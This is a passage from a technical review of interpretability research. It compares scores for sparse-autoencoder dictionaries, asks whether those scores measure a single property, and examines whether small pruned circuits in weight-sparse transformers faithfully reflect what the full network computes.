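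Filus and Pokuciński came closer to testing the scores. They trained a simple classifier on each dictionary's features, deleted the features that mattered most for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. Deleting one or two features reduced accuracy more in dictionaries with higher average scores. Because they had added the classifier themselves, this shows that a class depends on few features in these dictionaries, but not that the original model uses those features.

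### Predicting a unit from its description

For language models, the most common test is whether a description of a unit predicts when the unit fires. In an early version by Bills and colleagues (2023), GPT-4 described a neuron from five of the passages that activated it most, then guessed its activation on each token of new passages. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the true activations. According to Zhang and Wang, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more.

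Later versions only require predicting whether a passage activates the unit at all. This takes much less computation, but it can fail completely for rare features. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random set of test passages will probably contain neither. If so, a description that mentions only Socrates will look perfect, because the right prediction for every passage is "doesn't fire".

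Their own test, DAME, always gives a language model three passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the feature's range. The model has to rank them by activation using only the feature's description. The score is the proportion of questions for which the whole order is right, so random guessing would get 1 in 6. To check that DAME detects differences in activation strength, they made 80 synthetic features and compared each one's correct description with a version that swapped the high and middle activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80, while tests that only checked whether the feature fired did so for at most 22.

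A good result still doesn't show that a unit has one meaning, because a description like "fires on Socrates or Los Angeles" is short and predicts the feature very well. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that prediction is evidence relevant to monosemanticity but not proof of it. This kind of test addresses the third reading, a short description, and any mistakes the language model makes in writing or applying that description can affect the result.

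### The features that carry most of the activation

All these scores apply to one unit at a time, and Zhang and Wang tested whether a plain average over a dictionary hides anything. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. They ranked the features in each dictionary by average dominance, divided them into quarters, and ran DAME on 20 features from each quarter. In total, they evaluated more than 600 dictionaries and 28,000 features.

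Judges ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Accuracy was lower for the dominant quarter in about 65% of the dictionaries. The result held when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared features that fire equally often, and used a different language model to write or judge the descriptions.

The 2.3-point gap is statistically clear but small. Even if the top quarter accounted for all the activation, weighting features by dominance would lower the average dictionary's score by only 1.7 points. The gap is larger in some types of dictionary. In BatchTopK dictionaries, which fix the average number of active features, accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant.

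Two types, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant deficit. Zhang and Wang suspect that the settings left too many features active. They checked this on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, which also avoids using a language model as judge. When they controlled sparsity, all 15 JumpReLU dictionaries had a significant deficit, but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones did. This supports their explanation well for JumpReLU but less well for Gated. Across all types, 71 of the 105 synthetic dictionaries had a significant deficit.

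Dominant features are also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, a feature in the most dominant quarter has 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. On average, 21.5% of these redundant pairs fire in largely separate places, as sharded features do. In another 15.3%, one feature fires mostly where the other does.

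Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance only measures activation. A feature can be strongly active on almost every input and still have little influence on the output, for example if it represents something constant that later layers ignore. Zhang and Wang would need ablations to show that the least clear features are also the most important.

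More worryingly, sparser dictionaries tended to concentrate activation in dominant features, whereas one would hope that using fewer features per input breaks activations into finer and cleaner parts. In GPT-2 Small, this concentration occurred in 17 of the 18 combinations of width and dictionary type. Zhang and Wang leave open whether greater sparsity separates concepts or mostly suppresses minor features and shifts activation to a few large ones. If it mostly suppresses minor features, a lower L0 leaves fewer features to examine on each input, but they are the hardest to describe.

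## Whether the scores rank dictionaries in the same order

If interpretability is one property, a dictionary that does well on one score should usually do well on the others. Researchers can check this because they have trained hundreds of dictionaries and scored them in several ways.

### Spearman's and Kendall's correlations

The scores have different units, so most studies compare the orders they produce. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the dictionaries by each score and then correlates the two sets of ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of dictionary $i$, and none of the $n$ dictionaries tie,

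$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of dictionaries. A pair is concordant if both scores prefer the same dictionary and discordant if they prefer different ones. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The two scores therefore rank a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs in the same order. A Kendall correlation of 0.3 means they agree on 65% of pairs, whereas two unrelated scores would agree on about 50%.

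Suppose one score ranks five dictionaries A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four dictionaries move by one place, so Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. The scores disagree on two of the ten pairs, so Kendall's $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Because $\tau$ is usually closer to zero than $\rho$ for the same data, the two aren't directly comparable. If the scores are jointly normally distributed, a Kendall correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.44.

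### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 dictionaries on the eight tests in SAEBench. They found that better scores on sparsity and reconstruction don't reliably come with better scores on the other tests. Their main example is the Matryoshka dictionary, whose training requires small nested subsets of the features to reconstruct the activations on their own. It did slightly worse on the usual trade-off between L0 and reconstruction, but much better on tests of whether features separate concepts.

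Zhang and Wang analyzed 246 of SAEBench's dictionaries, from the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They used loss recovered as a proxy for completeness and SAEBench's description test as a proxy for monosemanticity. The rank correlation between these proxies was −0.66 overall and −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries, which have 4,096 features. Dictionaries that preserved more of the model's performance usually had features harder to describe.

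Some of the other tests closely followed one of these two scores. RAVEL uses a dictionary to swap one attribute of an entity between two inputs and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Its rank correlation with loss recovered was 0.97 on the Gemma dictionaries. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the features most relevant to one class and checks whether a classifier gets worse on that class more than on others. Its correlation with loss recovered was 0.77. The unlearning test ablates features to remove dangerous biological knowledge while keeping general knowledge. Its correlation was −0.56 with loss recovered and 0.49 with the description test.

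RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation are meant to measure how well features separate concepts. Zhang and Wang point out that both tests edit the dictionary's reconstruction, so if the reconstruction has lost a concept, the edit fails even if the dictionary's features separate concepts well. This seems right, so a correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence that better reconstruction comes with better separation. For three more of the eight tests, the best predictor combined two criteria, and its correlation with the test was only between 0.25 and 0.46.

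People who train dictionaries often monitor L0, reconstruction error and the share of dead features because testing feature descriptions takes much more computation. Zhang and Wang combined these three measures into one score and compared it with DAME, their test of whether a description predicts how strongly a feature fires. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the quarter of features that carry the most activation, but 0.36 for all features.

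The composite was even worse at picking out the best dictionaries. Its top ten shared one or two entries with DAME's. Judging from the p-value for the 0.36 correlation, there were about 50 entries, each a combination of dictionary family, architecture and width. Two random orderings of 50 entries would share two of their top ten on average, so the composite did no better than chance at identifying DAME's top ten.

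This comparison covers several base models, whose reconstruction errors aren't comparable. The mean squared error averaged 0.00034 for dictionaries trained on OPT-125M and 146 for SAEBench's Gemma dictionaries, mainly because the models' activations differ in scale. The OPT-125M dictionaries also had the lowest average L0, but got only about 44% on DAME, while every other family got over 60%. If Zhang and Wang ranked all the entries together, some of the disagreement between the scores comes from differences between base models rather than between dictionaries.

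### Interpretability and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed their sample to make such comparisons easier. They trained 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 features each, using five architectures at six levels of sparsity on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B). They measured interpretability with SAEBench's description test.

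Their other score was for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. A language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the feature's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

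Across all 90 dictionaries, the Kendall correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation depended heavily on L0.

| Approximate L0 | Kendall correlation | Share of pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

With only 15 dictionaries per row, two unrelated scores would have a correlation between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95% of samples, so only the first row's correlation is clearly different from zero. The six rows average 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the whole sample. This suggests that part of the overall agreement comes from sparser dictionaries doing better on both scores.

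However, the first three rows, which average 0.36, are within the range of L0 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparing dictionaries. The other three average about −0.03. Someone who thinks interpretability is one property could argue that the scores agree for dictionaries sparse enough to be useful, and that a dictionary with 500 active features per token is a poor test case.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was in its next token, which improved steering a lot. They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears for these features. But the −0.07 correlation they cite is between interpretability and the *percentage improvement* in steering from the selection. A dictionary that already steers well needs a larger absolute gain to improve by the same percentage. So more interpretable dictionaries could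 steer better both before and after selection, even if this correlation were zero.

Steering isn't one of the four properties, so even a zero correlation wouldn't refute the one-property view. Steering is closer to a test of whether a unit has a single causal role, while a description test concerns when the unit fires. A 2026 ACL paper found that features that look selective can still affect many concepts when used for steering. A low correlation between the two tests may therefore arise because what activates a feature differs from what the feature does.

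### Dictionaries for images

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scores on 27 image dictionaries, covering three types of autoencoder, three image encoders and three datasets. Of the 21 pairs of scores, only three had a correlation stronger than ±0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign to the one you would hope for. For example, dictionaries with more active features had less overlap between their feature directions, when ideally the sparser dictionaries would have less overlap.

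All three strong correlations are between the same three scores: the share of features that are active, the largest overlap between any two feature directions, and the similarity of those directions to the training data. The share of active features is almost constant within each type of autoencoder, at about 50% in the basic type, 20% in the TopK type and 0.8% in the matching-pursuit type. The largest overlap was 0.21 to 0.31 in the basic type and 0.75 to 1.00 in the others. The wrong sign therefore mostly comes from comparing the basic autoencoders with the other two types, which differ from them in more than sparsity.

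Six of the basic autoencoders, trained on two encoders and three datasets, have the same largest overlap to four decimal places, 0.2111. Separately trained dictionaries would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the two directions that overlap most may have kept their random starting values. Having half the features active is also about what random directions would produce. If these dictionaries never became sparse, we can learn little from their scores about how sparsity relates to the other properties.

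A more important result is that two scores disagree, although both are meant to measure whether a unit has a coherent meaning. MonoScore is the average similarity of the images that activate a unit. The other score comes from Bills and colleagues' description test, which Chiaburu and colleagues adapted from language models by dividing each image into 16 patches and having a model caption each one. The captions replace the passages of text, and the score is again the correlation between predicted and true activations.

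Chiaburu and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two scores. The rank correlation calculated from their published values is about −0.3 across all 27 dictionaries. Within the basic, TopK and matching-pursuit types, it is −0.68, −0.47 and 0.02, respectively.

Some of this probably comes from how similar the images were to begin with. One of the three datasets contains only photographs of birds, so any two of its images are fairly alike whichever unit they activate. MonoScore was highest on this dataset for all nine combinations of encoder and autoencoder type, while description-test scores were highest there for only three, the number expected by chance.

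The description test may also be at fault, since captions leave out visual details that a feature might respond to. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the test's scores with those of human participants and found a correlation of 0.62, but they used 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

### Agreement that is built in

A high correlation can also be misleading. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) tests interpretability without using a language model as a judge. GPT-4.1 wrote its 5,000 pairs of stories, and the two stories in each pair treat the same subject in contrasting ways. The score adds two numbers. The first is the largest difference in any feature's average activation between the two stories. The second is the largest amount by which any feature's activation on the pair departs from its average over all pairs.

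They compared this score with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 dictionaries and got a Spearman correlation of 0.55. The two scores ranked 70% of dictionary pairs in the same order. They then subtracted a penalty for less sparse dictionaries and tried different weights to find the one that gave the best agreement with SAEBench.

| Weight of the sparsity penalty | Spearman correlation | Share of pairs in agreement |
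|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 70.1% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 75.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 77.3% |

Gulko and colleagues' main result is a correlation of 0.71, but they chose the weight using the same 48 dictionaries they report the correlation for. They couldn't check the weight on new cases because SAEBench scores weren't available for the other 45 dictionaries they used. A weight of 1 already gives 0.68, though, so choosing the best weight probably didn't matter much.

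The larger problem is the penalty itself, which Gulko and colleagues added after early experiments showed that denser dictionaries were less interpretable. If SAEBench's score also falls as dictionaries get denser, subtracting a measure of density from any other score will tend to bring the two closer together. The 0.71 may be a fair estimate of how well CE-Bench can stand in for SAEBench, which was its purpose. The 0.55 is better evidence of how well two separate ways of measuring interpretability agree, but even that could partly reflect sparsity.

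### Noise and narrow samples

Two scores can measure the same property and still correlate weakly if both are noisy. Let the reliability $R$ of a score be the correlation between two independent repetitions of it. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

If both scores have a reliability of 0.6, their expected observed correlation is at most 0.6, even if the underlying properties are identical. Wang and colleagues found a value of 0.298, which corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.43. With these reliabilities, the true correlation would be about 0.72.

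Nobody has published reliabilities for all these scores, but several results suggest they are well below 1. When Zhang and Wang tested six dictionaries with different language models writing and judging the descriptions, DAME's average gap between the most dominant features and the rest ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points. On two other dictionaries, the DAME gap was 12 and 10 points, while an older test that only measures whether a feature fires showed no gap for the same features.

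Steering scores averaged only 0.13 to 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2, so Wang and colleagues were ranking dictionaries that nearly all steered badly. Small chance differences in judging could change the order.

Correlations also shrink when a sample covers a narrow range. Suppose two scores correlate at 0.8 across all the dictionaries one might train, but a study only includes dictionaries whose spread on the first score is 30% as wide. The standard correction for range gives an expected correlation of

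$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2 + 0.8^2 \times 0.3^2}} \approx 0.37$$

According to Zhang and Wang, significant differences between architectures are hard to detect with SAEBench's description test. If most dictionaries are about equally easy to describe, their order on this test is mostly noise and won't reliably match their order on other scores.

A weak positive correlation between two scores is poor evidence that they measure different properties, because noise moves correlations towards zero. But noise doesn't reverse correlations, so the correlation of −0.66 between loss recovered and the description test needs another explanation.

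### The effect of L0

L0 is the obvious candidate. SAEBench includes six levels of sparsity for each combination of model, width and architecture. A higher L0 allows more active features, which makes reconstruction easier but may also let in features that are harder to describe. If it does, the two scores would move in opposite directions across the sample, even if the dictionary with the better reconstruction also had the clearer features at any fixed L0.

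The partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the effect of a third variable. For scores $A$ and $B$,

$$r_{AB\cdot L_0} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AL_0}\,r_{BL_0}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AL_0}^2)(1-r_{BL_0}^2)}}$$

If L0 correlated at 0.9 with loss recovered and at −0.8 with the description score (invented but plausible numbers), L0 alone would produce a correlation of $0.9 \times (-0.8) = -0.72$ between the two scores. The observed −0.66 is slightly less negative, so the partial correlation controlling for L0 would be positive, at about 0.23. If the correlations with L0 were 0.6 and −0.5, the partial correlation would be about −0.52. Zhang and Wang don't report this calculation, so their result shows that the scores conflict across levels of sparsity, but not whether they still conflict when sparsity is fixed.

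They checked how L0, the number of active features, relates to DAME within 88 groups of dictionaries with the same width and architecture. In 60% of the groups, dictionaries with more active features tended to have lower DAME scores, but only 3.4% of the correlations were statistically significant, no more than expected by chance. Most groups had only three or six dictionaries, too few to detect anything except a very strong effect, so these results don't establish that L0 has little effect on DAME.

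The same confound can make scores agree. Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between stability and monosemanticity in a sample of dictionaries with different numbers of active features, and their stability formula gives sparser dictionaries higher scores. If sparser dictionaries also have more coherent features, some of that correlation would appear even if stability and monosemanticity were unrelated among dictionaries with the same L0.

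However, if sparsity causes features to have clearer meanings, controlling for L0 also removes a real reason for the scores to agree. A partial correlation shows only whether the scores still agree among equally sparse dictionaries. That is what someone needs to know when choosing between architectures at the same L0, but deciding how sparse to make a dictionary requires the unadjusted correlation.

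### What would count as evidence

A better study would measure each property in at least two ways, on dictionaries with the same base model, width and L0. Researchers could then check whether two tests of the same property agree more closely than tests of different properties.

| Tests of the same property | Tests of different properties | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree about equally well | One property |
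| Agree | Agree much less, or conflict | Several properties |
| Don't agree | Any result | Neither view is supported, because the tests are too poor |

The results for language models tentatively suggest that interpretability is several properties rather than one. CE-Bench's untuned score and SAEBench's description test are both meant to measure how interpretable features are, and they correlate at 0.55. For single features, Zhang and Wang cite a correlation of 0.61 between two kinds of description test. Loss recovered and the description test, which are supposed to measure different things, correlate at −0.66. But these figures come from different samples, and the last one might change sign at a fixed L0.

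The image dictionaries fit the third row. MonoScore and the description test disagree, though they should agree if each measures whether a unit has one meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these scores alone is enough to verify that a dictionary is interpretable, and their results support this. They also describe alignment with human interpretation as "a multi-faceted problem", but two bad measures of one property could disagree in the same way.

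The comparison at matched L0 by Wang and colleagues is the closest to a controlled test, and its sparsest row favours the one-property view. That row's Kendall correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.74, higher than the agreement between CE-Bench and SAEBench. But each row mixes three base models, so a model whose features are both easy to describe and easy to steer with could produce the correlation even if its dictionaries did not differ. None of these studies includes a circuit's size or faithfulness, so only L0 and reconstruction represent two of the four properties.

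## Whether a small circuit is a faithful one

Compactness and faithfulness are easier to compare in circuits than in dictionaries, because researchers can count a circuit's parts and then check what those parts do in the full network. The clearest case so far is the weight-sparse transformer, in which Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller than in dense models. A 2026 replication found that such circuits can be small and readable but still give a wrong picture of how the network does the task.

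### Sparse training and pruning

In a dense transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream, so the network can spread one concept over many channels. Gao and colleagues made this difficult by removing most of the connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training.

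They then pruned the network separately for each task, where a task is a choice between two ways of continuing some code. The search minimizes

$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

where the constant $c$ sets the price of a node. Afterwards, they adjusted the number of nodes until the task loss was 0.15, which means that the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. They did 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task to tune the search. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's output, because the pruned networks were badly calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

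This objective rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the full network, so evidence that a circuit is faithful has to come from elsewhere. Gao and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. One is the necessity test, which their circuits pass.

The other is prediction. Because their nesting circuit averages over the preceding text, an unmatched open bracket in a code comment should make the network close a flat list as if it were nested. They tested this, and it did. The failure on very long lists even appeared in dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence in the paper, because an account unrelated to the network's real computation would be unlikely to predict its mistakes. But it concerns one of three circuits that they chose because they seemed simple, whereas the 16-fold figure is an average over 20 tasks.

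### Drori's four tests

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained one dense and three weight-sparse two-layer transformers on simple stories. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones at the same loss, mostly held up. It held for all three sparse models on two tasks and for two of the three on a third task. The circuits also looked interpretable. But earlier studies had found that similar masking can do well on image tasks even in networks with random weights, so Drori checked whether the network actually uses the circuits that pruning found.

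In the ordinary version of this task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gives these answers with a loss below 0.05, which means it typically assigns them a probability above 95%. The ordinary task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

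The nonsense circuit has to be larger, which is slightly reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few. The search has a lot of freedom, since there are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000. Checking whether the full network can do the task would rule out this circuit. But on tasks the network can do, pruning might still find a method the network doesn't use.

In the ordinary pronoun task, pruning seems to have removed the mechanism that directs attention to the name. In the full network, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the only signals left for the head to copy are strong on names and close to zero elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the network doesn't need to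 locate the name, and would miss a crucial part of what the full network does.

Some nodes play a different role after pruning. One activates negatively on female names in the pruned network but positively on male names in the full one. Another separates questions from statements in the pruned network, but in the full network its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

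**The wrong rule** The last test used prompts that name two people, where the correct pronoun refers to the first one named. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people have opposite genders, and two rules work equally well on those prompts.

| Prompt | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
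| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" (Alex is male) | him | her | him |

The full network is right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones. If it relied on the second name, it would get nearly all the same-gender prompts wrong, so it must mostly use the first. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss of 0.15. Unlike the full network, many of the resulting circuits relied on the second name, and they gave the right answer on same-gender prompts a probability near zero.

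The pruning data made this mistake possible, and adding same-gender prompts would prevent it, but only if someone had already thought of the alternative rule. The network may also have a weak version of the second rule alongside the first, which would fit its lower accuracy on same-gender prompts. In that case, pruning would have found a real but minor mechanism and discarded the main one, so the circuit would still be a bad guide to the network's behaviour.

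### How a pruned circuit can amplify a weak signal

Layer normalization explains part of how so few nodes can be enough. Before a transformer produces its output, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. In the version that Gao and colleagues used, this is the root mean square of the entries:

$$\text{norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

Suppose that the full network's final vector has a root mean square of 10 and a component of 5 in the direction that favours the right answer. After normalization, that component is 0.5. Now suppose that a pruned circuit keeps only a fifth of the nodes that write in this direction, so the component falls to 1. Pruning also removes nearly everything else from the vector, so its root mean square might fall to 1 as well. The normalized component would then be 1, twice as large as in the full network.

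Drori confirmed that the final vector is smaller in pruned models, then repeated the pruning with the divisor frozen at its value in the full network. In the example, this would reduce the component to 0.1, so the circuit would need more nodes. Freezing the divisor did lead to much larger circuits at the same loss.

Freezing the divisor didn't reliably make the circuits faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits from the larger model did better, but those from the smaller model did worse. Drori was surprised and suggested that the cause might be lucky or unlucky settings, since all 100 runs for a given model and task used the same ones. The rescaling step that Gao and colleagues apply to a circuit's output could also turn a weak preference into a strong one, and freezing the divisor would not prevent that.

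### Zero and mean ablation

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but doesn't conclude the same about sparse training. The results show that pruning can give a misleading picture of weight-sparse networks. They don't show whether these networks are easier to understand.

Unlike Gao's team, Drori used zero ablation instead of mean ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits. This surprised Gao's team, who had generally seen smaller circuits with mean ablation. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The four tests are therefore not direct evidence that the circuits in the original paper are wrong.

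However, they do weaken an argument that Gao and colleagues make for their method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation can push a network into states it would never normally reach, but argue that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, and so is unlikely to make a network look more interpretable than it is. That would be a good argument if pruning chose nodes at random, but it searches for sets of nodes whose removal helps, so it can find them even if they are very rare. Drori's nonsense circuit is an example under zero ablation, and the argument does not show that mean ablation avoids the same problem.

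Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in a circuit requires some version of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. The circuit must still work when each supposedly irrelevant node is given its activation from another training input, and when values with the same claimed meaning are swapped. In their early experiments, the first requirement was much harder to meet than mean ablation, and their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

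### How much the choice of ablation matters

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that a circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on how it is measured. They re-tested a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The score is the percentage of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.

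The circuit's discoverers had reported a faithfulness score of 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole nodes raised the score, and in the version closest to the discoverers' description of the circuit, the median was well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of with averages, lowered the score, as did ablating at every token instead of only at the tokens the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

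A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives $2/2.5 = 80\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues also got higher scores for the real circuit when they averaged the percentages. Scores varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

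Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to do. Zero ablation removes everything a node contributes, including whatever is the same on every prompt. The circuit then has to include the parts that work out that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar prompts leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

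Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used. They tested a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the activation from another input therefore has no effect, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Under zero ablation the connection is included, because setting its activation to zero destroys the position information. When the researchers searched for circuits with the same kind of ablation that defined the correct one, all three search algorithms they tried recovered it perfectly.

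This explains how two scores for one circuit can differ without either being wrong. The circuits that used the wrong pronoun rule are still unfaithful, because the full network doesn't behave that way on same-gender prompts under any definition of the task.

The problem persists in newer work. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports that a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovers 85% of a language model's refusal gap under a mild form of patching, but shifts the model towards compliance when researchers cut the circuit off from everything else. A score with a minimum of zero would hide this reversal. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning a model to save memory can also reverse what a circuit does, and that a standard measure of prediction quality may then rank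 the model as less damaged.

### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

Replying to Drori, a commenter who works on decomposing network parameters reported similar problems and suggested that they arise because many nodes in a large network have effects that cancel out. By choosing which of these nodes to remove, one can get almost any output from a few remaining nodes.

Suppose three nodes push the output towards the right answer by +2, +5 and −5, for a total of +2. A circuit that contains only the first node also gives +2, so it matches the full network even though it leaves out two nodes that affect the output. Removing only the second node from the full network would give −3, and removing only the third would give +7. The effects of these two nodes might cancel only on the task's prompts. Leaving out just one node of a cancelling pair can also make a circuit produce nonsense. If one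 node favours "is" by 3 and another opposes it by 3, the full network has no preference, but a circuit without the second node favours "is".

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary decide which of the discarded nodes to remove. Give each discarded node $i$ a multiplier $m_i$ between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (intact). Ordinary pruning only checks the case where every multiplier is 0. The adversary looks for the worst case:

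$$\max_{m}\; D\big(\text{full network},\ \text{network with multipliers } m\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. In the example, the adversary would remove the +5 node and leave the −5 node, and the circuit would fail. With 1,000 discarded nodes, there are $2^{1000}$ on/off combinations, so in practice the adversary searches by gradient ascent. The commenter adds that this also removes the need to freeze layer normalization.

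Bushnaq and colleagues built this test into their decomposition's training, so two pieces both count as important if they can be removed together but not separately.

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition passes only against a weak adversary. Its divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83 when the adversary takes 20 optimization steps, 3.8 at 80 steps and 25 at 160. They describe it as somewhat robust at about 20 steps and not at all robust at 160 or more, but add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. One reason, according to the commenter, is that a strong enough adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The test is meant to limit this by making the adversary use one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs instead of tailoring them to each one.

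Adversarial ablation is a better test than removing all the discarded parts at once, because it checks cases where those parts no longer cancel each other out. But it still has the problem that Miller and colleagues identified. The result depends on how strong the adversary is and what it is allowed to do, which researchers also have to choose and report.

### Testing single weights without pruning

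If pruning is at fault, sparse training needs to be tested without it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description of an individual weight could predict when that weight matters, using models from both Gao's team and Drori. They used text from the full range of each model's training data, or a close substitute, instead of text from one narrow task.

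For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to pick out those places. One weight, for instance, matters when the current token is "import" or "from". To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

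Here $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ is its loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is its loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies. A function $f$ passes if restoring the weight only where $f$ applies recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and $f$ applies to no more than half of the text. The stricter version requires $f$ to pass reliably on average over ten fresh samples of text.

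| Model | Pass on one fresh sample | Pass reliably over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and training data. The sparse model's advantage is about twofold on one sample and more than sixfold over ten samples, so luck explains much of the dense model's apparent interpretability. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models stays the same.

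This supports Drori's distinction between sparse training and pruning, because changing one weight in an otherwise intact network doesn't involve selecting a convenient set of ablations. But some of the gap may come from dense networks spreading their computation over far more nonzero weights, which makes each weight's effect smaller and harder to tell from noise. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the order also holds among weights with similar effects, but their dense models have hardly any weights with large effects.

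Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strict test. Some may fail because the functions mostly check a token and its neighbours and can't easily express something like "inside an open string". The test also shows only when a weight matters, so a weight could pass without anyone knowing what it does in a circuit.

Sparse weights alone don't seem to be enough. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that image transformers made sparse *after* training had larger circuits than the original dense models. At 90% sparsity, the circuits were also slightly less faithful, although those models had lost almost all their accuracy. The benefit may therefore depend on the network learning under the constraint. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models, which are trained this way, need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. The survey *Understanding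 AI from the Inside* (2026) describes preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as still difficult.

### Conflict in principle and in practice

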